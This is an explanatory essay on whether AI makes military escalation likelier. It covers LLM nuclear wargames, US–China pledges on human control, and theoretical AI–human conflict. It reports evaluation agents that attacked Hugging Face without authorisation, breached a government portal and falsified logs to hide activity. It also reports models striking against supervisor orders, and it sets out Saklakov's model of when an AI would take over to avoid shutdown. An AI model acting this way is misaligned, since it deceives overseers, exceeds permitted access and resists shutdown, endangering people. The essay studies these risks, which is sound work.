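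## Does AI in military decisions make escalation more likely?

People made every decision in the Taiwan wargames. In a real war there, software would probably pick many of the targets, and some weapons might fire without an order. Whether that makes escalation more likely depends on which decisions a military hands over to software and how much time its officers have to check them.

### From sorting intelligence to firing weapons

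The oldest of these uses is sorting intelligence. The Pentagon's Project Maven analyses drone images and video and marks possible targets, and NATO bought a version of the system in 2025. An analyst can check what the software marks, but nobody has time to search the thousands of images where it marked nothing.

When software recommends an action, officers review a ranked list or a draft plan and may never see the options it left out. How closely they check the recommendation depends on the pace of the war. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that intelligence officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name proposed by Lavender, a system that marked suspected militants in Gaza. The officers reportedly knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. At that rate one officer could approve 180 names an hour, and about 18 would be mistakes if the checks caught nothing.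 The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined every target independently.

The US defence department has expanded its use of commercial language models in intelligence and operational planning, according to Verkkouutiset's *Tekoälymallit eskaloivat kriisien simulaatiot ydinsodiksi*. Infostart's *Atomháborút is kirobbantana a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) repeats press reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in their operation in Venezuela in January 2026. Claude's role in the operation has not been publicly established.

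When software acts by itself, people can review its actions only beforehand, when they choose the target or set the rules. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones it sent against Russian air bases in June 2025 lost their signal and used AI to finish the planned route. People had picked the targets, but they could no longer call those drones back. The United States plans to let software act by itself more often. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

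More is publicly known about which AI systems militaries buy than about how they use them. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, whom Jacobs quotes in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, thinks major powers already use AI in wargames but is unsure how much they use it in real decisions. He expects planners to rely on it most when time is shortest, which is also when they are least able to check it.

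### How a flash war could start

In a "flash war", automated systems on both sides respond to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before any commander can intervene. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, popularised the idea in *Army of None* (2018).

Suppose Arden and Velm both patrol a strait with armed drones that may fire in self-defence without human approval. A Velm drone turns sharply to avoid a fishing boat. Arden's software classifies the turn as an attack and jams the drone's radio. Velm's software counts the silent drone as a combat loss and fires at the jammer. Arden's system traces the missile to a launcher on Velm's coast and destroys it. The coastal batteries nearby have orders to fire before Arden can hit them too, so they launch missiles at Arden's ships.

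All this takes less than two minutes. Arden's duty officer has seen the first alert and is still trying to reach the defence minister. The minister will hear about the dead sailors long before hearing about the fishing boat. Neither government chose to fight, but each must now respond to an attack.

Whether fast replies cause escalation depends on how violent each one is compared with the act it answers. Suppose each reply is r times as violent as that act and takes ten seconds. Five minutes leaves time for 30 replies, the last of which is r³⁰ times as violent as the opening act. If r is 1.2, that is about 237 times as violent, but if r is 0.9, it is about 4% as violent and the exchange dies out. Officers who took five minutes over each reply would have made only one. Automation therefore makes an aggressive rule for replying far more dangerous, but it would also let a restrained rule calm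 the exchange quickly. Neither side knows the other's rule, and a reply that one side's software rates as mild may be rated much more severe by the other's.

### What stopped the flash crash

The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the joint report of the two American market regulators, it began when an investment firm started an automated programme to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The programme sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' algorithms bought the contracts and resold them, largely to one another. That raised the volume, so the programme sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day.

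Then a safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. The pause clearly helped: buyers returned, and share prices regained most of their losses within about 20 minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, some at a cent a share. Economists still argue about what caused the fall, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day.

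A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone and cancel trades afterwards, but war has no equivalent authority that can stop both sides at once, and a missile strike can't be undone. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters, whose buying can slow the fall, whereas damage in war provokes retaliation. Arden could program its drones to pause, but it would lose them if Velm's kept firing. The two governments could agree on matching pauses, though each would have to trust software it couldn't inspect.

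In other ways the comparison with share trading exaggerates the danger. Shares change hands in milliseconds, while missiles take minutes to arrive and launchers run out of them. Most attacks on another country's territory still need an order from a person. A flash war is most plausible in cyberspace, in missile defence and between drones operating close together, and it would become a much larger war only if governments had also automated decisions to escalate further.

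RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame about a confrontation in East Asia between China and the United States with its allies. Players could choose how much freedom to give their machines. They used those settings to signal resolve, and the machines' speed led to escalation that nobody had intended. This was a single exploratory game, so it supports the idea that such escalation can happen but can't show how often it would.

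### The first wargames with language models

Later experiments had AI make national leaders' decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had one language model run all eight invented nations in each game. A game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day, and the model chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. Each of five models played ten games in each of three scenarios.

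Each action had a severity score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All the models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over a game. In the "neutral" scenario, which opened without any conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm used them in about 7%, which suggests that this training makes a large difference. However, the designers had given some nations clashing ambitions, so even the neutral scenario contained reasons to fight.

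*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with human players, whom Rivera and colleagues did not include. The researchers recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise an American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams facing the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9.

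The models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also preferred to let an AI weapon select targets. The models were poor at imitating people. Their simulated discussions contained hardly any disagreement, and describing every player as a pacifist, or as an "aggressive sociopath", made no significant difference to a team's choices. This makes them a poor guide to what a reckless opponent will do.

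Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so the exact escalation rates they found are out of date. Newer work still uses their methods and has found some of the same problems.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved simultaneously on each turn. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Occasionally the game replaced a side's chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that side knew it was accidental.

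At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of 21 war games played by large language models, according to Tom's Hardware's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. Strategic nuclear war, meaning all-out attacks on the enemy's homeland, was much rarer.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it threatened strategic attack or went further | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear war |
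|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached strategic war twice, both times because the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini reached it once, by deliberate choice. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, and Jacobs mistakes them for models overriding their own reasoning.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons. It used them in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear strike while its opponent was still predicting only a conventional attack. A test without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look safe. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the effect.

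No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, and opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. These results are worrying for anyone who hopes an AI adviser will suggest ways to de-escalate, but the models were playing to win a contest that always produced a winner.

### Do the results hold up?

Nobody seems to have published an exact replication of Payne's tournament. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 models newer than Rivera's, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes their findings as similar. Better reasoning didn't solve the problem, and some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

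*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is the closest thing to a challenge to Payne's results. League and Dawson put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and let them write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. The players avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell whether the goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They estimate that a few hundred runs of one model could settle the question.

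Their result matters because a real military adviser would also have a goal, since governments tell their staffs to win disputes. If an explicit objective sets off escalation, the effect is worrying even if it comes from the game's design.

Models appear less likely to escalate when tested on single decisions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2, to expert-written scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but nuclear threats made up between 8% and 22% of answers. Over 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, a model with a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would use a nuclear weapon in about 28% of games. GPT-5.2's 64% is still much higher, so the repeated exchanges in a crisis, or Payne's rules, must account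 for some of the gap.

The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases it chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. Models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike but would make the same decision when it was framed as a move in an academic game. A refusal in a safety test may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it is built into planning software and never asked the question so directly.

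Other simulations have ended less violently. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes some in which nuclear use was usually limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

### Does simulated play say anything about real command?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that wargames played by language models produce data about the models and very little about wars run by people. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement. They aren't surprised that models escalate, because models learn from a literature full of threats and resolve. Governments advertise their willingness to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private, so those doubts rarely reach the training data.

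Nobody should read Payne's 95% as a forecast, but League and Dawson argue that the models are worth studying if they are going to advise commanders. Running more games won't remove a bias that a model brings to every game, but comparing the model with other models and with people might expose it. In League and Dawson's own series of Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened, which is a good example of a model reproducing history instead of reasoning.

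Simulations can also influence policy without predicting anything. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame with human players, ended in a simulated nuclear holocaust, and the players came away shaken. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) credits the game with helping to turn officials against the idea that they could control nuclear escalation.

None of these AI experiments shows what a leader does with a model's advice, which is the largest gap in the evidence. A study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) provides some evidence. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, and those who knew more relied on it less. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, but the result suggests that training officers would help more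 than simply requiring them to sign off.

### How AI could prevent mistakes

Human commanders also make terrible errors, and better information might have prevented some of them. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer recorded the plane climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them. Software that flagged the contradiction might have saved the aircraft.

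The case of Stanislav Petrov is more ambiguous. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm because a real attack would have been much larger. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI system might not have reached the same conclusion, since Soviet doctrine called for rapid retaliation. But the early-warning system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles, and better software might never have raised the alarm.

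AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose a warning leaves Arden's president 20 minutes to respond, and checking it takes 12. If AI cuts the checking to 4 minutes, the president has 16 minutes to decide instead of 8. This helps only if the president gets to use the saved time. If Arden's generals use it to shorten the launch timetable, and Velm's generals do the same, both countries can launch sooner, but their leaders have no more time to think than before.

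The safest uses are probably those in which software can delay an attack or flag problems with it but can't start one. Even then, good analysis may not lead to restraint. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn. So the case against letting machines respond to attacks on their own is fairly strong, at least for responses that go beyond shooting down incoming missiles. The evidence doesn't yet show whether AI that only advises makes escalation more or less likely overall. Its goals, its deadlines and the habits of its users could each change the effect.

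### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the military use of AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the most specific account of the discussion to the broadcaster CNBC the next day. He said the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Bessent added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Trump himself spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd.

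China's version was more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

Fakti's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* points out that Bessent's statement left it unclear whether the leaders had agreed on any written mechanism or a schedule for further talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and the first covers far more than the second. An officer who approves 180 names an hour could satisfy a rule that only requires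 human involvement. The drones in the strait would also have complied with a rule about major operations, because each of their early shots was a small act of self-defence.

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that both governments' summaries included the point. Jensen and colleagues count some form of this commitment from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea. These pledges cover the decision itself but not necessarily the warnings and advice that lead up to it. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, Hirsh (2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how AI should be used in nuclear command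 and control. Two Senate bills introduced in June 2026 would protect human judgement and accountability in American military AI more broadly, but Frudd reports that neither has passed.

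## What if an AI system is the attacker?

Trump and Xi's understanding about human control covers AI that a military has chosen to use, but not a system that attacks without orders. Agents have already broken into other organisations' computers without orders, and a foreign government that suffered such a break-in might blame the country the agents came from. An AI system that fought governments for its own aims would be a different kind of enemy, and so far it exists only in theory.

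### The break-ins of 2026

The best-documented case began on 11 July, when agents in a hacking evaluation run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the attack and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents also falsified logs to hide their activity, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

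Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The breach came closer to an international dispute than the Hugging Face attack did, but Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered it.

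### Whose agents, and whose orders?

The Hugging Face case shows how long it can take to identify an attacker. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after the attack became public.

Suppose AI agents from a laboratory in Velm broke into Arden's main power company on the same timetable. Arden asks Velm on the 16th whether it is responsible. Velm's government checks with its army and spy agencies and honestly says no. On the 20th it has to admit that the agents came from Velm. Arden now has reason to doubt the rest of Velm's account, including the claim that nobody ordered the attack.

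Tracing an attack to a laboratory doesn't settle whether a government was behind it. International law generally holds a state responsible for a private company's actions only if the state instructed, directed or controlled them. Many lawyers think a state must also try to stop harmful cyber activity it knows is coming from its territory, though governments disagree about how binding that duty is. Arden might therefore have a fair complaint about Velm's lax supervision even if Velm didn't attack it.

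Governments have misread intrusions before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers entered Pentagon computers, and some officials suspected Baghdad. The culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. Investigators found them within weeks, and the suspicion led to nothing worse. If runaway AI agents were responsible, investigators might have nobody to arrest, and the logs might be false.

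### A hotline for AI accidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such cases. Their announcements used almost the same words, except that Washington wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent described it as a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A separate dialogue is meant to prevent misunderstandings more generally.

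Neither announcement defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. By that standard, an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify.

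Chinese negotiators seem to see the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists the questions that remained: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report. Triolo adds that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Even that wouldn't have helped on 16 July, because OpenAI didn't yet know it had anything to report.

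A message through the channel also has to be believable. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, doubts that either government has a clear way to assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". A state that had ordered an attack could claim that its agents had escaped. Suppose Arden initially thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If Velm would always call after an accident, and would call with the same story after half of its deliberate attacks, a call should raise Arden's estimate of the chance of an accident from 50% to about 67%.

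A call is much more convincing if it comes before Arden has noticed anything, because governments rarely give away an operation that is still secret. If Velm would make such a call after only 5% of deliberate attacks, the chance of an accident rises to about 95%. The channel would therefore be most useful if developers detected their own runaway agents before the victims did, which didn't happen at Hugging Face.

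So far the channel is mostly an agreement to set one up, though it is too early to call it a failure. There is no public sign yet that either government has used it. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, but there seems to be no public account of its results.

The AI channel may also be fragile. China and the US held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so a trade dispute could interrupt it. Beijing suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but UA.News reports that they have rarely used it. Their defence officials held separate talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November, and those talks might provide another route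 if the AI channel closed.

### Could people bargain with a hostile AI?

A hotline connects two governments that both want to stop a runaway system. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein instead considers a conflict in which AI systems are one of the sides. He applies the bargaining model, in which war is wasteful and both sides should prefer a deal, and argues that the usual obstacles to a deal would be especially large.

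His argument concerns systems that have aims conflicting with people's, can plan around what opponents will do, and are roughly as powerful as people. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain. The systems wouldn't need their own government, because they could fight as rebels inside existing countries if enough of them could act together. The Hugging Face attack suggests that AI agents can coordinate without permission, although these agents were trying to understand a test, and about 500 of them didn't take part.

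Each side's odds of winning such a war would be hard to judge. No war of this kind has happened before, and a score on a test of AI ability doesn't translate into a chance of victory. Researchers also understand little of how models reach their decisions, and models can behave differently in conditions developers haven't tested. The two sides could still make a deal if they agreed on the odds, even if both were unsure of them. But Goldstein expects people and AI systems to analyse evidence differently, and both would have reasons to bluff.

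He also expects people to be overconfident, because many think of AI as a tool that could never really fight back. The two sides could then demand more in total than there is to share, as two over-optimistic states might.

A deal would also be hard to keep because the AI system would probably be growing stronger, as Velm was in the earlier model. Goldstein thinks its abilities could improve in sudden jumps, which would make the problem worse. His claim about jumps is open to question. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent jumps come from tests that give no credit for partial success, and that the underlying ability grows more smoothly.

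Some of the most obvious deals would change the balance of power. Letting a system improve itself would make it stronger, while an off switch would make it weaker. A compromise over either is hard to reach because the side that gives way will be in a weaker position in the next dispute.

### Limits on a war with machines

People often limit their wars without a formal agreement, by sparing cities or not using poison gas. The economist Thomas Schelling called these obvious stopping places focal points. They work partly because both sides have something similar to lose, but Goldstein points out that an AI system may have no civilians, cities or territory, and that biological weapons wouldn't harm it. The computers it runs on may also be in human cities, so people might be unable to attack it without killing other people.

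He illustrates the problem with a simple game. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4. If both fight without limits, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. If the opponent shows restraint with probability q, restraint is worth 0.4q and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), so restraint is better only when q is above one half. Two human armies with a shared history might each be that confident in the other, but people fighting an AI system for the first time probably wouldn't be.

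Goldstein may underestimate what an AI system would have to lose. It would still need chips and electricity, and it might value its copies. He himself mentions publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing centre, so that each side knows what it would lose by attacking. But a system with many backups would lose less in such an exchange than a country would.

### When would an AI choose to fight?

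Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when seizing control would pay for an AI system that doesn't mind harming people. In each period it runs, the system gains 1. As before, d measures how much the next period counts compared with this one. People shut the system down with probability q in each period. If it cooperates, it can expect a total of 1/(1 − d(1 − q)). If it takes over, it pays a one-time cost k, gains nothing else in that period, and then runs for ever without the risk of shutdown. It fights if

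d/(1 − d) − k > 1/(1 − d(1 − q)).

The table shows the largest loss at which fighting would be worthwhile, measured in periods of normal operation. Saklakov gives the examples with shutdown risks of 1%, 10% and 50%, and the other two follow from his formula.

| Weight on the next period (d) | Chance of shutdown per period (q) | Highest cost worth paying (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | About 8 |
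| 0.99 | 0.01% | None; it wouldn't fight even for free |
| 0.9 | 10% | About 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | None; it wouldn't fight even for free |

Patient systems are the most dangerous, because they have the most to lose from shutdown. Promising not to shut such a system down would make it less likely to fight, but people would give up their main protection against having misjudged it.

Saklakov then adds a human authority that can strike first. If the AI system would lose nothing by fighting, the authority expects betrayal and shuts the system down, and the system fights because it expects to be shut down. Peace is stable only if the system would be worse off fighting.

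The conclusion depends on four strong assumptions: a takeover always succeeds, the risk of shutdown never changes, one AI system faces one united authority, and each knows the other's incentives. The first matters a great deal. With d at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, a successful takeover is worth 99 and cooperation about 50. If failure means shutdown, a takeover is worth attempting only when its chance of success is above about 51%, even if the takeover itself causes the AI system no losses, and good security could push the chance below that.

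The last assumption is the least realistic. Saklakov himself argues that checking a complex system's incentives may be too hard in practice, so people might attack a system that had no intention of fighting, or trust one that did. He also claims that nearly every misaligned system would want to avoid shutdown, but this rests on theorems about randomly drawn goals, and developers don't choose goals that way. The model is best used to identify which conditions make conflict worse, not to estimate how likely conflict is.

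### The case for peace

Goldstein doesn't think war is inevitable. Trade could make peace more valuable to both sides, and AI systems could trade more easily if they could own property and enforce contracts. He and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose giving them these rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a place in democratic politics, because democracies rarely fight one another.

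In Saklakov's model, legal protection would lower the chance of shutdown and trade would raise the gains from cooperation. If protection cut the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per period, cooperation would be worth about 91 to the patient system instead of 50. If trade then added 10% to its income in each period, cooperation would be worth about 100. A takeover without any losses would be worth 99, so the system would have no reason to attempt one.

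An AI system with legal rights would still have to believe that people wouldn't withdraw them later, and it would have to keep wanting what people could sell. A system that could eventually do everything more cheaply by itself might gain more by taking people's land and power stations than by trading for them. Property would also make the system stronger, which brings back the problem of deals that shift power. Voting rights look even harder, since a system that could copy itself could also multiply its votes. Legal standing is therefore more promising for systems that depend on people than for systems that no longer need them.

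### Last resorts

Once OpenAI had identified its agents, it moved to contain them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer of RAND, examines three ways governments could respond to a system that had spread around the world beyond anyone's control. The three differ greatly in how much harm they would do to society.

Releasing other AI systems to hunt down the rogue one, or to compete with it for computing power, would disrupt ordinary life least. But these systems would need to operate on other people's computers with little supervision, and they might escape control too. Shutting down the internet worldwide would do much more harm, because payments, deliveries and hospitals depend on it, and governments would need it to coordinate their response. The internet has no single off switch, so many countries and companies would have to act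 together, and copies of the rogue AI on disconnected machines would survive.

The most destructive option is to disable the system's hardware with the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions. Many people could die from the loss of electricity, clean water and medical care, and some copies of the system might still be running. Vermeer doubts that the tools available today would be enough. The pulse would also damage neighbouring countries' power grids, and if those countries had not consented, they could reasonably treat it as an attack.

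## What would victory mean?

A government that destroyed a runaway AI system could claim victory even if its own power grid was wrecked. In a war between states, what counts as victory depends on what the attacker wanted. One state might attack another's AI programme to reach a capability first, delay its rival, destroy the programme, force its rival to accept political terms, or stop anyone from building a dangerous system. The attacker could achieve one of these aims and fail completely at another.

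### Five aims

Arden has reached a capability first if it has a working system that Velm lacks. It can test its own system but can't be sure what Velm is hiding. The lead lasts until Velm steals, copies or matches the system. In "Arms race", a fictional scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, China steals the weights of American models in 2027 and catches up by June, then falls behind again because it has weaker infrastructure and less practical know-how. A lead in using AI may outlast a lead in inventing it. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe a future in which America's rivals are more than a year behind in building AGI but several years behind in applying it. They also concede that a fast follower might get the benefits without ever leading. Frelinger and Mueller want the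 United States to focus on avoiding strategic disaster and keeping its options open, however the race goes, rather than on coming first.

Delay succeeds if Velm's next model arrives later than it otherwise would have, but nobody can observe when it would have arrived. Retaliation can also erase most of the lead that Arden gains. If Arden starts six months behind, sets Velm back a year and then loses four months to retaliation, it ends up two months ahead instead of six. In "Arms race", an American cyberattack sets China back a month. Five months later, China demands a pause in military AI and ties the demand to action against Taiwan.

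To destroy Velm's programme, Arden would have to ensure that Velm couldn't restart it with the surviving chips, weights and people. From outside, a ruined programme looks much like a hidden one, so Arden would need inspectors or troops in Velm to be sure. The result would last only until Velm rebuilt, and the attack might make Velm more determined to rebuild, as the Osirak raid may have made Iraq.

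Political terms are easier to observe, because Velm has to sign something and then act on it. They last as long as Velm likes them or fears another attack. Such a victory can be unclear. In one ending of "Arms race", China blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear action, and the United States agrees to pause some military AI programmes and impose no further export restrictions on AI hardware. In return, China pauses its own programmes, lifts tariffs and guarantees supplies of critical minerals. Each government has forced terms on the other, and neither can check that the other is keeping them.

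Preventing anyone from building a dangerous system is the most demanding aim, because the victor must also refrain from building one. If Arden wrecks Velm's programme because it considers superintelligence too dangerous, then builds one itself, it has failed at this aim. Success would be hard to confirm, because a secret project could also show no outward signs until it was finished. It would last only while dangerous training needed large, visible data centres. In "The Corked Bottle", a future described by Pavel and colleagues, an AI accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI. The United States and China both cheat, and each watches the other for suspicious scientific breakthroughs or jumps in economic growth.

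### Could any lead be decisive?

To have a decisive strategic advantage, a state would need to be safe from retaliation and able to make its rivals obey. Analysts have suggested several ways AI might bring this about, but none has been tested. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the effect of AGI on American competition with China has received comparatively little rigorous study. The most detailed sceptical case is an essay by the political scientist Alex Weisiger for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

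Cyber operations are the route to victory with the most evidence, since AI models have already found unknown software flaws and taken over a simulated company network. An attacker with a large stock of such flaws might disable a rival's communications, power and weapons at the same time, before anyone could repair them. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, although Russia has had every reason to try in Ukraine. He adds that even AGI would have no reliable way into computers cut off from outside networks. That is a little too strong, because Stuxnet reached isolated Iranian machines on infected USB drives. But an attacker can't rehearse against the real target, and cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from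 the prime minister telling their commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

Finding submarines and mobile missile launchers would threaten retaliation more directly. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. AI could combine faint clues from satellites, drones and underwater microphones that human analysts would miss. The main objection is that the search has to be almost perfect. Suppose Velm has 60 launchers and Arden has a 95% chance of destroying each. On average three survive, and if each attempt is independent, Arden has less than a 5% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99% per launcher, the chance is only about 55%. A new sensor that exposed every launcher at once would improve those odds, but a single countermeasure might hide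 them all again. Submarines are harder still to find because seawater blocks radar and light, and AI can't recover signals that never reach a sensor.

Missile defence looks most promising when combined with a successful search. If three of Velm's missiles survive with one warhead each, and Arden's defences stop 90% of warheads, Arden has a 73% chance of escaping unharmed. But if the survivor is a submarine with 12 missiles carrying three warheads each, the chance of stopping all 36 falls to about 2%. AI might help interceptors tell warheads from decoys, but Velm can add decoys cheaply, since a light balloon moves through space just like a warhead. Arden's leaders would have to bet their cities on a defence that had never faced a real attack. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike while nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and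 easier to launch than to stop.

It is hard to rule out new weapons that nobody has thought of yet. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States used atomic bombs less than seven years later. AI might shorten that interval and give its owner several unexpected weapons at once. However, a new weapon still has to be tested, manufactured and deployed, and opponents adapt. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides answered drones with jamming and simple nets. He expects any AI weapon that worked well to become the enemy's main target, so its owner would depend on factories to replace the losses. Even a revolutionary weapon may not make opponents obey. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

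Faster economic growth might produce the most lasting advantage. If two economies start equal, and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 3%, the first is about ten times as large after a decade. It could then afford to pursue all the other routes at once. At 10% a year, it would be only about twice as large. Nobody knows whether power stations, mines and factories could expand fast enough to support 30%. Growth also takes years, which gives rivals time to notice it, copy it, rearm or attack. A poor country with nuclear weapons can still deter a rich one, as North Korea does.

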